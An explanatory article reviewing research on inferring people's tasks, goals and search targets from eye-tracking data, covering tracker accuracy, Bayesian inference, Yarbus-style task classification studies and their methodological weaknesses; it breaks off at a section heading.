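# Inferring people's intentions and goals from where they look

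## What an eye tracker measures and how a goal is inferred from it

Gaze-based intention inference means estimating what a person wants or intends to do from a record of where they look. The record comes from an eye tracker, which is now usually a camera with an infrared lamp. Software compares the record with the looking habits of people whose goals the researchers already know, and picks the goal that fits best. Researchers have tried this on people viewing pictures, searching, reading, reaching for objects, playing board games and, more recently, judging text written by AI systems. Before recording anything, researchers choose which kind of intention to infer and which goals the software can pick from, and these choices account for much of the wide variation in results.

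### From the eye to the screen

People see sharply only in a small part of the visual field. The fovea, the region of the retina with the finest resolution, spans about 1.5 degrees of visual angle according to *Inferring Intent and Action from Gaze in Naturalistic Behavior* (Lukander, Toivanen and Puolamäki, 2017). Another common figure is 2 degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Detail falls off with distance from this region, so people have to move their eyes to point the fovea at whatever they want to examine. They typically do this several times a second, according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024).

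The eye moves from one spot to the next in fast jumps called saccades. Between saccades it pauses on one spot, typically for 200 to 300 milliseconds, and takes in detail. This pause is called a fixation, and the whole sequence of saccades and fixations is called a scanpath.

A camera-based tracker finds the centre of the pupil in each image of the eye, along with the small reflection of the lamp on the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the image and the reflection stays nearly in place, whereas both move together when the head shifts a little sideways. The offset between them is therefore a fairly good measure of how far the eye has turned.

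The software must then convert that offset into a position on the screen. The pupil does not point exactly where the person is looking, and the discrepancy differs between people, so most sessions begin with a calibration. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The participant looks at between 1 and 13 targets in known places, and the software fits a function that converts offsets into screen coordinates. A second set of targets then shows how far the estimates are from the true positions.

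For most screen-based commercial trackers, the error is around 0.5 degrees. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, that is about half a centimetre, or two to three letters of ordinary text. Manufacturers of the 15 trackers compared in *Eye tracker calibration* (2024) state errors between 0.3 and 0.75 degrees, but a laboratory may not achieve the same accuracy. The error is much larger without calibration. Nyström and colleagues cite a calibration-free design that was off by 4 degrees on average across 367 people. Brighter light also shrinks the pupil and shifts its centre, so the tracker can register a gaze shift of several degrees when the eye has not turned.

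Trackers worn like glasses are also less exact. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 1.73 to 3.37 degrees from a study of eye contact between partners. The partners sat about 1.5 metres apart, and at that distance a person's eyes and mouth are less than 3 degrees apart, so the researchers counted any look at the face as eye contact.

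An eye tracker outputs a stream of coordinates, from 30 to more than 1,000 a second. Software uses thresholds to divide the stream into fixations and saccades. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) quotes one published rule, which counts a movement as a saccade if it exceeds 30 degrees per second and also passes set limits on acceleration and distance. Other settings can yield a different number of fixations, with different durations, from the same recording, so two studies may disagree about how long people looked partly because their software settings differed.

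To work out what someone looked at from gaze coordinates, researchers define target areas (usually called "areas of interest" in the literature), which are regions of the screen or scene such as a card, a word or a cup. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of defining them. The researcher can outline each object and count the fixations that fall inside, or mark each object's centre and assign every fixation to the nearest centre, sometimes with a maximum distance.

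On a nearly empty display, large areas of interest cause no problems because people rarely fixate blank space. Crowded displays are harder. An area that is too small misses fixations, and tracker error can assign them to a neighbouring object. Hooge and colleagues advise a margin at least as wide as the tracker's error, which for good equipment means areas of 1 degree or more. In an earlier model by Orquin and Holmqvist, an area had to be 3.2 degrees to capture 80% of fixations. Hooge and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, partly because the model spreads fixations evenly over an area, while people look near the middle of objects.

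### What "intention" can mean

Suppose a woman is making tea for a guest. Her fingers are closing to fit the kettle's handle, she is about to lift the kettle, she means to serve the tea, and she prefers tea to coffee, as she does most days. People use "intention" for any of these four things, both in everyday speech and in a fair amount of technical writing. A system that correctly identifies one of them may provide no information about the other three.

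Philosophers of action have names for the first three. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, distinguished motor, proximal and distal intentions. A distal intention sets a goal and prompts planning for how to reach it. A person can form one years ahead and leave most details open. A proximal intention fits the plan to the situation the person now perceives and includes the decision to start. A motor intention specifies the movement itself. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, give the example of a cup, which people grasp differently depending on whether they want to drink from it or turn it upside down. Belardinelli (2023), in *Gaze-based intention estimation*, gives time scales of hundreds of milliseconds for motor intentions, a few seconds for proximal ones, and minutes or more for distal ones.

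The philosopher Chiara Brozzo objected to calling motor intentions "intentions", arguing that people have little conscious access to them and cannot weigh them against their other beliefs and plans, as they can with ordinary intentions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie grant much of this but reply that the proximal intention constrains which motor intentions arise, so the two normally stay consistent. For interpreting gaze, the label matters less than the account's claim that the distal intention stays active during the action and is used to check whether the steps still serve the goal. A single glance at the kettle may therefore guide the grip, prepare the next step or check on the plan, and the gaze coordinates alone are not enough to determine which.

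The woman's liking for tea is a preference, which falls outside Pacherie's scheme. A goal is what a person is trying to bring about in a task, here a guest with a cup of tea. A preference is for one outcome over others, whether or not the person is pursuing it now. The woman still prefers tea to coffee when she is asleep, and she will make coffee if the guest asks for it. So even a correctly inferred goal is only indirect evidence of what someone prefers.

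### What a look leaves open

A look alone is not enough to establish any of the four. One reason is that people can attend to something without pointing their eyes at it. A driver watching the road ahead, for example, can notice a cyclist at the edge of view. Psychologists call this covert attention, and an eye tracker does not record it. Researchers disagree about how serious a problem this is for gaze research. Keith Rayner, who did much of the classic work on eye movements in reading, held that in tasks like reading, the eyes and attention are mostly in the same place, or else attention has moved ahead to where the eyes are about to land. If Rayner was right, gaze is a decent but imperfect stand-in for attention in many tasks.

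Looking at a thing does not guarantee that the person has recognised it. Hessels and colleagues recount an experiment in which people searched for a circle among letter Cs. On 5 to 55% of trials, a searcher fixated the circle, moved on to another item and then came back, apparently because the eyes had moved before the brain finished processing the circle. The absence of a look can be stronger evidence. If someone's gaze never came close enough to a logo to make it out, they did not consciously notice it.

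Intentions and preferences are even further removed from what an eye tracker measures. A cook may look at a hot pan to avoid touching it, and a shopper may stare at a label because they want the product or because the small print is hard to read. People tend to look longer at what they find attractive, but also at things that are hard to see or understand, as Hooge and colleagues warned in 2025. The link is strongest for physical actions, where the eyes usually move before the hand, and it weakens as researchers go from predicting the next movement to inferring lasting preferences.

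### The inference as an inverse problem

Cause runs from goal to gaze. Alfred Yarbus's picture study of the 1960s, in which viewers' scanpaths over one painting changed with the question he had put to them, is the best-known demonstration. Inferring the goal means running this backwards, from effect to cause, and mathematicians call a task of that type an inverse problem. The trouble is that many goals can produce the same look. Bayes' rule is the standard way to deal with it:

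P(goal | gaze) ∝ P(gaze | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal given the observed gaze. The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that goal would look in this way, and P(goal), the prior, is the probability of the goal before any gaze is observed. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one computes the right side for every goal on the list and divides each result by the total.

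Suppose the woman in the kitchen will make either tea or toast, each with probability 0.5. She looks at the kettle. Earlier recordings show that such a look has probability 0.6 among people making tea and 0.2 among people making toast. The score for tea is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the score for toast is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The total is 0.40, so the probability that she will make tea is now 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

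The result also depends on the prior. If the woman makes toast three times as often as tea, the scores become 0.6 × 0.25 for tea and 0.2 × 0.75 for toast. Both are 0.15, so the same look now makes the two goals equally likely. With equal priors, a second look of the same kind would raise the probability of tea from 0.75 to 0.90, provided it is independent of the first given the goal. Successive looks are seldom independent, because people return to things they have just looked at, and a calculation that ignores this gives probabilities that are too extreme.

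The more serious weakness is that the calculation divides all the probability among a candidate set, a list of possible goals fixed in advance. If the woman actually wants to fill a hot-water bottle, which is not on the list, the calculation still gives tea a probability of 0.75. Nothing in that result indicates that her real goal is missing. Even if the look were very unusual for both listed goals, with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, the result would still be 0.75, because the calculation uses only the ratio of the two probabilities.

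A designer can add a candidate goal called "something else". Suppose the priors are 0.4 for tea, 0.4 for toast and 0.2 for something else, and a person with an unlisted goal looks at the kettle with probability 0.3. The probability of tea then drops to about 0.63. The 0.3 has to be guessed, because there are no recordings of people pursuing goals that nobody anticipated. The designer can also have the system withhold an answer when the look is improbable under every candidate. This catches the 0.006 case but misses the hot-water bottle case, because that look was ordinary for someone making tea.

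More sophisticated methods still choose from a given set of goals. Some systems match behaviour against a library of stored plans. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2018) point out in *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition* that these systems are inflexible when a person departs from the library. Their own system generates plans as it runs, but it still assigns probabilities to a given set of possible intentions. Many other studies do not model P(gaze | goal) explicitly and instead train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict a goal directly from features such as fixation durations. A standard classifier also chooses among the labels it was trained on, and the mix of goals in its training examples usually acts as a prior, even if the researchers did not intend it to.

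### Reading an accuracy figure

A program's accuracy can only be judged against the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve, which is 25% with four equally common tasks and 50% with two. When some tasks are more common than others, guessing can do better. If 70 of 100 recordings come from people making tea, a program that ignores the eye data and always answers "tea" scores 70%. Guessing can also score well by luck when the sample is small. With 40 recordings and four equally common tasks, it gets 14 or more right, or at least 35%, about one time in ten. The chance level also depends on the number of candidate goals, so a researcher can raise the accuracy by giving the program fewer goals to choose from, and 60% among ten goals may be a better result than 80% among two.

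It also matters whose data the test used. In a test on new people, the test data includes nobody whose recordings trained the classifier. A weaker and easier procedure pools everyone's recordings and sets some aside at random, so the same people appear in both the training and test data. Lukander and colleagues found considerable differences between individuals in the studies they reviewed, both in how people look and in how well the equipment tracks them. A classifier can exploit these differences. For example, if one participant contributed mostly tea recordings and also has unusually long fixations, or a tracker that reads slightly too far to the left, the classifier can score well by recognising the participant, which doesn't help with new people.

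Testing a system on the people whose data trained it is legitimate when the product will be used that way, as with a wheelchair control that learns the habits of its one user. Such a test does not show that the system works for people in general. Results may also not carry over to new pictures, rooms and tasks. Lukander and colleagues warn that machine-learning methods may give unexpected results outside the context in which they were trained, and in 2017 they knew of no method that worked across conditions.

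## Guessing a viewer's task from how they look at a picture

The Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded one person's eye movements over Ilya Repin's painting *They Did Not Expect Him*, also known as *Unexpected Visitor*, under seven different instructions. The painting shows a revolutionary coming home to his family from exile. The first time, the observer simply looked. The later instructions were to estimate how well off the family was, give the people's ages, guess what the family had been doing before the visitor came in, remember the clothes, remember where the people and objects were, and estimate how long the visitor had been away. Each viewing lasted three minutes, with an optical device attached to the white of the eye and the head held almost still.

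Yarbus published the seven scanpaths in a book that came out in English in 1967, and the differences between them are easy to see. When the task concerned the ages, the clothes or the length of the absence, the observer looked mainly at the people. Under the other four instructions, the fixations spread further over the furniture and the background. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026) point out in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* that the book also includes scanpaths from seven people who viewed the painting without instructions, and that these differed less from each other than the one observer's did from task to task. So the task seemed to affect gaze more than the person did. But only one person did the seven tasks, although later authors often write of Yarbus's "observers".

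The inverse Yarbus problem is to infer a viewer's task from their gaze. As *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions* notes, most work on it uses recordings for which the researchers already know the task, usually because they assigned it. This makes guesses easy to score, but it also means the true task is always among the candidates, which is seldom the case outside a laboratory.

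### The test that failed

Greene, Liu and Wolfe published a direct test in 2012. Participants viewed grey-scale photographs of people from the *Life* magazine archive for 10 seconds each, and did one of four tasks. They had to memorise the picture, judge which decade it came from, judge how well the people in it knew each other, or judge how wealthy they were.

The researchers computed seven numbers from each recording. *Classification of Visual and Linguistic Tasks using Eye-movement Features* (Coco and Keller, 2014) lists them as the number of fixations, their mean duration, the mean length of the saccades, the share of the picture that the fixations covered (counting a 1-degree circle around each), and the shares of viewing time spent on faces, on bodies and on everything else. The researchers then tried three kinds of classifier. One worked by correlation. The other two, linear discriminant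 analysis and a support vector machine, place boundaries between the tasks in the space of the seven numbers and label a new recording by which side it falls on.

The accuracy was 25.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Results were similar for shorter viewing times and for times of up to 60 seconds. Human judges who looked at the scanpaths could not identify the task either. However, a classifier could identify which photograph and which participant a recording came from more accurately than by guessing. The recordings therefore contained usable information, but in these data the picture and the person were easier to identify than the task.

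Greene, Liu and Wolfe concluded that static scanpaths alone did not seem to be enough to infer a complex mental state, though some other aspect of eye movements might be. Their seven numbers discard a lot, including the order of the fixations and which particular face or object the person looked at. Some of the numbers may hardly depend on the task. *The Changing Landscape*, a review of research on how people look at scenes, cites an experiment by Castelhano and colleagues in which the task changed where people looked but not how long their fixations lasted.

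### Small gains from the same recordings

Two groups reanalyzed Greene's recordings with other methods. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, added information about the first five fixations and a map of how densely the fixations covered the picture. They also used boosting, which combines many weak classifiers and trains each new one mainly on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. Accuracy rose to 34.12%, which random guessing would reach about once in 10,000 attempts. Kanan, Ray and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis*, applied stronger off-the-shelf learning algorithms and reached 37.9%. They could also infer which picture was being viewed and who was viewing it.

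These results refute the claim that the recordings contain no information about the task. But a system with 37.9% accuracy is wrong more than 60% of the time, which is far too often for practical use.

Borji and Itti also repeated Yarbus's own experiment, with 21 observers, 15 scenes (including Repin's painting) and all seven instructions. Their classifier identified the right task 24.21% of the time, compared with 14.29% for guessing. This performance is nearly the same as on Greene's data, because in both cases the classifier's accuracy is about 12% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

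A task can change gaze visibly, as in Yarbus's drawings, and still be hard to infer from a single recording, because people doing the same task can differ more than the averages for different tasks. Suppose people who memorise a picture make 30 fixations on average and people who judge its date make 28, while individuals in both groups range from 20 to 40. With enough participants, an experimenter will detect the difference between the averages, but a single recording with 29 fixations provides almost no evidence for either task. Greene accepts that task affects gaze. *Task-Conditioned Gaze Prediction from Language-Based Scene Semantics* (Greene and Hansen, 2026) describes human gaze as "profoundly task-driven" and addresses the forward problem of predicting where people will look from their task.

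### A model for every picture and every task

The largest reported improvement on Greene's four tasks came from a different approach. *Inferring Visual Task from Eye Movements* (Haji-Abolhassani, 2014), a doctoral thesis at McGill University, reports 59.64% accuracy. Haji-Abolhassani used Greene's photographs, tasks and procedure but recorded five new participants, all graduate students. Each did all four tasks on all 64 photographs, which gave 1,280 recordings. Later papers, including *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021), sometimes mistakenly list this work as a third reanalysis of Greene's recordings.

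The method uses hidden Markov models. A Markov model describes a process that moves between a few states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In a *hidden* Markov model, the states cannot be observed directly, but each produces observations with certain probabilities. Here the hidden state is what the viewer is attending to, such as a face or a telephone, and the observation is where the fixation lands. The two can differ because of covert attention or because people often look near an object rather than exactly at it.

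Haji-Abolhassani built each model from recordings of one photograph under one task:

1. Pool all the fixations from the training recordings and use a clustering algorithm to find the centres of the most heavily viewed spots.
2. Turn each centre into a state, surrounded by a round, bell-shaped zone in which its fixations are likely to land. Allow moves from any state to any other.
3. Adjust the centres, the probabilities of starting in each state and the probabilities of moving between states until the training scanpaths are as probable as possible. Repeat this with 2 to 10 states and keep the version that fits the training scanpaths best.

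For a new scanpath over the same photograph, the program computes how probable that scanpath is under each of the four task models:

P(scanpath | task) = Σ π(s₁) b(o₁ | s₁) × a(s₂ | s₁) b(o₂ | s₂) × … × a(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) b(oₙ | sₙ)

In this formula, π is the probability of starting in a state, a is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and b is the probability that a fixation lands at point o when the viewer attends to state s. The sum covers every possible sequence of hidden states because the actual sequence is unknown. Bayes' rule with equal priors then converts the four results into probabilities for the four tasks.

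Suppose a photograph contains one face and one telephone, and viewers attend to exactly what they look at. Suppose also that viewers judging how well people know each other start on the face with probability 0.8 and move from there to the telephone with probability 0.1. For viewers judging wealth, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. A scanpath from face to telephone then has a probability of 0.08 under the first task and 0.20 under the second. If these are the only two possible tasks and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the viewer was judging wealth is 0.20 / 0.28, or about 0.71.

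Haji-Abolhassani also tested the method with parts removed. Without information about order, accuracy fell by 15.51% on average but stayed above chance. Without information about location, the method failed completely. A version with no hidden states, which assigned each fixation to the nearest centre, reached only 31.54%. The thesis attributes this last gap to covert attention, but much of it may come from lost information about location, because this version ignores how far a fixation lies from the nearest centre. It counts a look at an empty corner as a look at the closest hot spot.

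Every photograph needed its own four models, which makes 256 in all. The program could identify a viewer's task only on pictures for which it had already processed scanpaths from other people doing the same task, so it could not handle a new picture. The test was stricter about people. Each participant contributed one recording per task and photograph, so when the program tested a recording, the model for the correct task came from the four other participants. The accuracy is probably slightly inflated, because Haji-Abolhassani set the width of the zones to 4.5 degrees, the value that gave the highest accuracy on these same recordings.

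The jump from about 35% to about 60% can't be credited to a better algorithm alone, because the program also used much more specific information, namely where people with each task tend to look in that photograph. This limits its practical use for inferring the intentions of someone looking at a new scene. The limit matters less for a fixed display, such as a cockpit panel, where a designer could collect the recordings in advance.

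### When the tasks themselves are very different

A classifier can identify a viewer's task without any knowledge of the picture if the tasks call for different kinds of eye movement. In *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements*, Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues (2013) had 12 people search photographs for a small letter, memorise photographs, read news paragraphs, and move their eyes over "pseudo-text", in which block shapes replaced the letters. The researchers summarised each recording in eight numbers, which described the number of fixations, their durations or the lengths of the saccades, but not where the person looked. They then used a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the numbers as independent of each other for a given task, to predict which of the four tasks the person was doing.

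It was right about 75% of the time within a session and about 68% of the time when the training and test recordings came from different days. Guessing gives 25%. (The paper's own discussion section puts the within-session figure at over 80%, and Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun (2015) repeat that number, but the results section gives 75.3% and 73.9% for the two days.)

The standard objection is that a score like this may reflect what is on the screen more than what is in the viewer's mind. Text is set in straight, regular lines, and readers move their eyes along them in short steps, so a classifier that separates reading from picture viewing may only be detecting the presence of text. Cole and colleagues regard such results as outside the spirit of the inverse Yarbus problem, which concerns mental operations that people could apply to almost any picture. Eye tracking is also unnecessary for this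 distinction when a computer displays the text, because software can identify the content directly.

Henderson and colleagues anticipated the objection and separately tested the two tasks that used photographs. The classifier told searching from memorising with 80 to 83% accuracy within a session, where guessing gives 50%. Across days, accuracy averaged about 75% and was reliably above chance for only 8 of the 12 participants. This is decent evidence that the task matters even when the type of stimulus is the same. It is weakened by the fact that participants did the tasks in the same order in both sessions, so tiredness or a slow drift in the tracker would have coincided with particular tasks. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each participant, so they did not test whether the method works on new people. That matters for theory as well as for products, because, as Kardan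 et al. (2015) explain, if mental processes shape eye movements in a lawful way, it should be possible to infer one viewer's task from how other viewers' eyes move.

Coco and Keller kept the stimuli more constant, using the same 24 scenes for three tasks. One group counted objects of a given kind, another described such an object aloud, and a third named at least five objects in the scene. According to Cole and colleagues, the viewer's task could be guessed from eye movements with 84% accuracy, against 33% by chance. Coco and Keller argue that tasks can be told apart when the mental operations behind them differ, and that Greene's four tasks were too alike. All four were purely visual, so people could use similar strategies for them, whereas describing and naming also require the viewer to find words and speak.

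The argument is plausible and fits most of the results so far, but the 84% is hard to interpret. The time before the first eye movement alone gave up to 79% accuracy, and the procedure before that movement differed between the three tasks. Searchers and describers read a cue word just before the scene appeared, while namers got no cue. Each participant also did only one task, so unless the classifier was tested on new people, it could have identified the task by recognising the person. Cole and colleagues tried Coco and Keller's method on their own recordings and did no better than chance.

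In their own experiment, Cole and colleagues had students silently search indoor and outdoor scenes for a hidden "Z" or "N", memorise them, or rate how pleasant they were. They trained a convolutional neural network, which learns small filters and slides them along the data, to identify the task. Its input was the raw horizontal and vertical gaze positions and the pupil size for the first six seconds of each viewing, with no fixations or saccades computed. They tuned the network on recordings from 124 students, then retrained and tested it on recordings from another 77. Accuracy was 52.6% on the first set and 53.7% on the second, against 33% for guessing. Leaving out the pupil size made no reliable difference. When the team instead trained a network on pictures of the scanpaths, accuracy dropped to about 44%, perhaps because later points covered earlier ones.

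The network often confused memorising with the other two tasks, about equally, but it separated searching from rating fairly well. One possible explanation is that people who memorise a scene both hunt for details and linger on whatever interests them. Each recording is labelled with the instruction the person received, but at any given second the person may be doing something closer to one of the other tasks, and no classifier can fully correct for that mismatch.

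Cole and colleagues pooled the recordings from all participants and split them at random, so the same students appeared in the training and test data. This was also true of the second set of students, because the researchers trained the network from scratch on that set before testing it there. They suspect that results like theirs are close to the best possible for this problem. That seems too pessimistic when the program has recordings of people viewing the same picture, but it may be true when the program has only the raw eye movements.

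### The seven tasks again, with 144 people

Fačevicová and colleagues ran a far larger replication of Yarbus's experiment in 2026. They showed Repin's painting to 144 people, each of whom did all seven tasks. They divided the painting into seven areas (the visitor, his wife, his mother, the children, the maid, the furniture and the background) and added up each person's fixation time in each area. They used linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each task and uses Bayes' rule to choose among the tasks.

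People view pictures at very different speeds, so the viewing times were analyzed both in seconds and as proportions of the total. One participant spent 8.3 seconds on the visitor, 5.4 on the other people and 4.3 on the rest of the painting. Another spent 2.2, 1.4 and 1.0 seconds. Their proportions were almost identical, with just under half the time spent on the visitor. An analysis of the proportions identified the task 51.7% of the time and an analysis of the absolute times 54.4%, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

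This is much better than Borji and Itti's 24.21% on the same seven instructions, even though the classifier is very simple. The likely reason is the same as for the hidden Markov result. A program that handles only one painting, in which a researcher has outlined the visitor by hand, can learn that people estimating how long he was away spend more than half their time looking at him. General features used across 15 scenes can't capture a detail so specific to one picture.

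The errors also reflect what the painting shows. In the analysis of proportions, the program often mistook viewers who were estimating the family's circumstances for viewers who were looking freely or remembering positions, because viewers look at the furniture and the background in all three tasks. It also confused remembering the clothes with judging the ages. Viewers look at the people in both tasks, and the total time spent looking at each person does not show whether they looked at the face or the coat.

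Results can also depend on how researchers outline the areas of a picture. In 2009, DeAngelus and Pelz found that 17 observers asked what the family had been doing spent about half their time looking at the furniture, mainly the tabletop. In the 2026 study, observers given this question spent around 15% of their time on the furniture and about 30% on the children. The children sit next to the table, so Fačevicová and colleagues suspect that the two teams may have assigned similar looks to different areas.

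No participant did the same task twice, so the classifier could not have learned how a particular person does a particular task. In that respect the test is close to a test on new people, though only for this painting. The order of the tasks is a bigger worry. Everyone did the seven tasks in Yarbus's order in one session of about 13 minutes, with logic puzzles in between, and could move on whenever they felt finished. By the seventh viewing they knew the painting well and looked at it only briefly. A program given absolute times can therefore partly identify a viewing's position in the session instead of its task. Using proportions removes the effect of overall pace, but familiarity may also change what people look at.

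### 82% with artificial recordings

The highest accuracy reported for Greene's four tasks comes from Sadhu, Pandev and colleagues (2025), in *Task Decoding based on Eye Movements using Synthetic Data Augmentation*. They started with 320 real recordings of 16 people viewing 20 photographs, and trained generative networks to produce artificial recordings with similar statistics. When they added 1,600 artificial recordings to the real ones, their best classifier reached 82% accuracy. In the abstract, they present this as a rise from 28.1%.

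That baseline comes from a different, weaker classifier. On the real recordings alone, the classifier that later reached 82% scored 34.6%, and the best of the five tested scored 35.9%. Both scores are close to what Borji and Itti, and Kanan and colleagues, reported a decade earlier.

The test data are a more serious problem. Sadhu and colleagues describe mixing real and artificial recordings, then using 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the test portion had the same mix as the whole, five out of six recordings in it were artificial. A classifier could then reach 82% overall by getting 91.5% of the artificial recordings right and still only 34.6% of the real ones. They report no separate score for real recordings and do not describe keeping any participant out of the training data. The generative networks had also learned from the real recordings, so artificial training examples could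 contain information about real test examples.

Training on artificial data can be legitimate, and it might help here. To find out, researchers would have to set aside all the recordings from a few participants before generating any artificial data, and test only on those recordings. Until someone does that, accuracy for real viewers on these tasks, without picture-specific models, remains between 30 and 40 percent.

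### Recognising the viewer

Greene, Liu and Wolfe could identify the observer but not the task, and newer work suggests that this was not due to chance. In *Conceptual priorities shape individual gaze patterns during naturalistic visual attention*, Haskins, Packard and Robertson (2025) had 61 people use virtual-reality headsets to explore 100 real-world scenes that surrounded them. The participants had no task and could look wherever they liked for 16 seconds per scene.

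The researchers then modelled each person's gaze in three ways. The first model used only positions in space, such as a habit of looking near the horizon. The second used visual features from a computer-vision network. The third used captions of every part of each scene, in which online volunteers or workers described what a thing was, how it related to its surroundings and what it might be for. A large language model turned these captions into numbers. Two objects that look nothing alike, such as a flag and a football, can get similar numbers because people connect both with national identity.

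According to *Your Gaze Has a Signature*, Dartmouth's account of the journal version published in 2026, the models built on visual features and on captions could both tell individuals apart, and the caption model did so most accurately. In an office, one person might keep looking at keyboards and notepads, and another at mouldings and other architectural details. About half of the participants came back a week later to view new scenes, and the models from their first visit still predicted what would draw their gaze. In the first two seconds, people's gaze depended mostly on the layout of the scene, then on prominent objects, and only after about eight seconds on what things meant. Many experiments on task inference record gaze for 10 seconds or less, so they would capture little of that last stage.

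In the journal version, the researchers call this pattern an "attentional fingerprint", which may suggest more precision than the method has. An earlier conference abstract, *Gaze patterns modeled with a LLM*, reports a related test with autistic and non-autistic viewers, in which a classifier used gaze to distinguish between the two members of a pair. It was correct 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The difference between people is stable, but the method is not accurate enough for uses such as unlocking a phone.

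These personal habits make it harder to infer a task, since a program may mistake them for signs of the task. They also reflect what interests a person, which is closer to a preference than anything in the task studies. But interest only loosely predicts what someone would choose, and according to the Dartmouth account, eye-tracking data alone may not reveal a person's politics or personality. Robertson still sees a privacy risk as manufacturers build eye tracking into more devices, and says in NEPM's *Your gaze is as unique as a fingerprint, says Dartmouth study* (2026) that technology companies should treat gaze as sensitive behavioural data.

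## Guessing what a person is looking for in a picture or a text

A person may be looking for something specific to one picture or text, such as a sheep in a field or the reason an island's taxes went up. Inferring this is more useful than telling apart general tasks that suit almost any photograph, such as memorising it or judging how wealthy a family looks, because a program that can identify the target could point to it. It is also harder to set up, because researchers can list four general tasks in advance but not everything a person might look for, and the right answer may be a whole sentence.

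### Inferring the target from wrong looks

People who search for an object tend to look at things that resemble it before they find it. Someone looking for a sheep may first look at a cow. Zhang and Kreiman (2020), in *What am I Searching for*, use these "error fixations" to infer the target. Their program, InferNet, measures resemblance by comparing a neural network's internal responses to different parts of a picture. The network had already been trained to recognise objects in photographs, and InferNet needs no training on gaze.

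InferNet works as follows:

1. Cut out a small square of the picture, 28 by 28 pixels, around an error fixation.
2. In the full picture, black out the objects the person has looked at so far, since none of them was the target.
3. Feed both images to the recognition network and compute how much each part of the picture resembles the cut-out. Do this at several layers of the network and keep the highest similarity for each location.
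4. Repeat for every error fixation and add up the resulting maps.
5. Guess the location with the highest total. If the target isn't there, cross that location out and guess again.

InferNet is scored by the share of guesses it saves compared with random guessing. In one search task, six objects stood at equal distances from the centre of a plain background. After one error fixation, five objects remained, so random guessing needed three attempts on average, while InferNet needed 2.80. Averaged over different numbers of error fixations, InferNet saved only 3.8% of the guesses. In the other task, which used cluttered natural scenes, it saved 19% on average, from 13% after one error fixation to 28% after seven.

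Zhang and Kreiman also tested a program that ignores gaze and picks whatever stands out most in the picture. In the natural scenes it did better than the other simple alternatives, because the targets were fairly large and conspicuous, but InferNet still did better. So the wrong looks do contain information about the target. But the no-gaze program is a weak comparison, because it dates from 1998 and does not recognise objects. A modern vision model might guess the target better without gaze.

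The same doubt applies to the human guessers in the study, who saw another person's error fixations and tried to infer the target. In natural scenes they saved 61% of the guesses after one error fixation, far more than InferNet, but they could not do the task with the plain arrays. Zhang and Kreiman suggest that people use the context of a scene. People may also have guessed partly from the scene alone, because some objects in it are much more likely targets than others. To find out how much the fixations helped, researchers would have to test guessers who see the scene without them.

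InferNet can also guess the category of the object, choosing among 1,000 categories. Its top guess was right 6% of the time after one error fixation and at most 4% of the time after more. After eight error fixations, the right category was among its top four guesses 28% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time with one guess and 0.4% with four, but this is a weak baseline because a program could rule out most of the categories from the picture alone.

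The researchers gave InferNet only the looks they knew to be wrong, but in a real search, a program would also have to identify them. *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking* (2025) notes that few studies have tried to tell whether a particular fixation is on the target. Its experiment recorded brain activity as well as eye movements while people looked for icons on a computer desktop or tools in a cluttered workshop.

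### When the target is missing from the picture

Much recent work uses COCO-Search18, a collection of gaze recordings from ten people searching everyday photographs for one of 18 kinds of object, such as a fork, a clock or a microwave. Half of the 6,202 photographs did not contain the target.

Including photographs without the target makes the test fairer. Nishiyasu and Sato (2024) warn in *Gaze Scanpath Transformer* that if the target is always in the picture, a program can work it out from the picture and ignore the gaze. For example, if a photograph shows a toilet and none of the other 17 kinds of object, the target must be the toilet. They therefore mixed the halves of the collection with and without the target, and did not include which half a photograph came from in the program's input. The program labels every part of the picture by object type and marks which parts the person fixated,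 for how long and in what order. It named the right target 46% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing.

A later program called GLAM reached 58% accuracy on the same mixture. In *Gaze-Language Alignment for Zero-Shot Prediction of Visual Search Targets*, Mondal, Sendhilnathan and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe how a person would search for each kind of object, including what it looks like and where it is usually found. GLAM then matches a scanpath to the closest description. This lets it infer kinds of object whose gaze recordings it was not trained on, though with only 30% accuracy and only if it has a description of the object.

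GLAM's 58% combines about 78% when the target was in the picture and 39% when it wasn't. Much of the 78% probably comes from searchers having already found the object. In a 2026 comparison, a model that only named the object under the last fixation was right 62% of the time on pictures containing the target, compared with 54% for Nishiyasu and Sato's program. GLAM needed at least 90% of the scanpath, or two to three fixations on average, to predict these targets correctly, and an assistant that recognises the target only once the person is looking at it doesn't save them any searching.

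Pictures without the target are better evidence about intention, because there is no final look at the target to reveal the answer. GLAM's accuracy on these pictures rose to about 30% after the first fifth of the fixations, or roughly one look out of six. Mondal and colleagues attribute this to people using context to look early at places where the object would normally be. This is a modest success, but with only ten searchers it is weak evidence of how well the method would work for other people.

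### Choosing a reader's question from three

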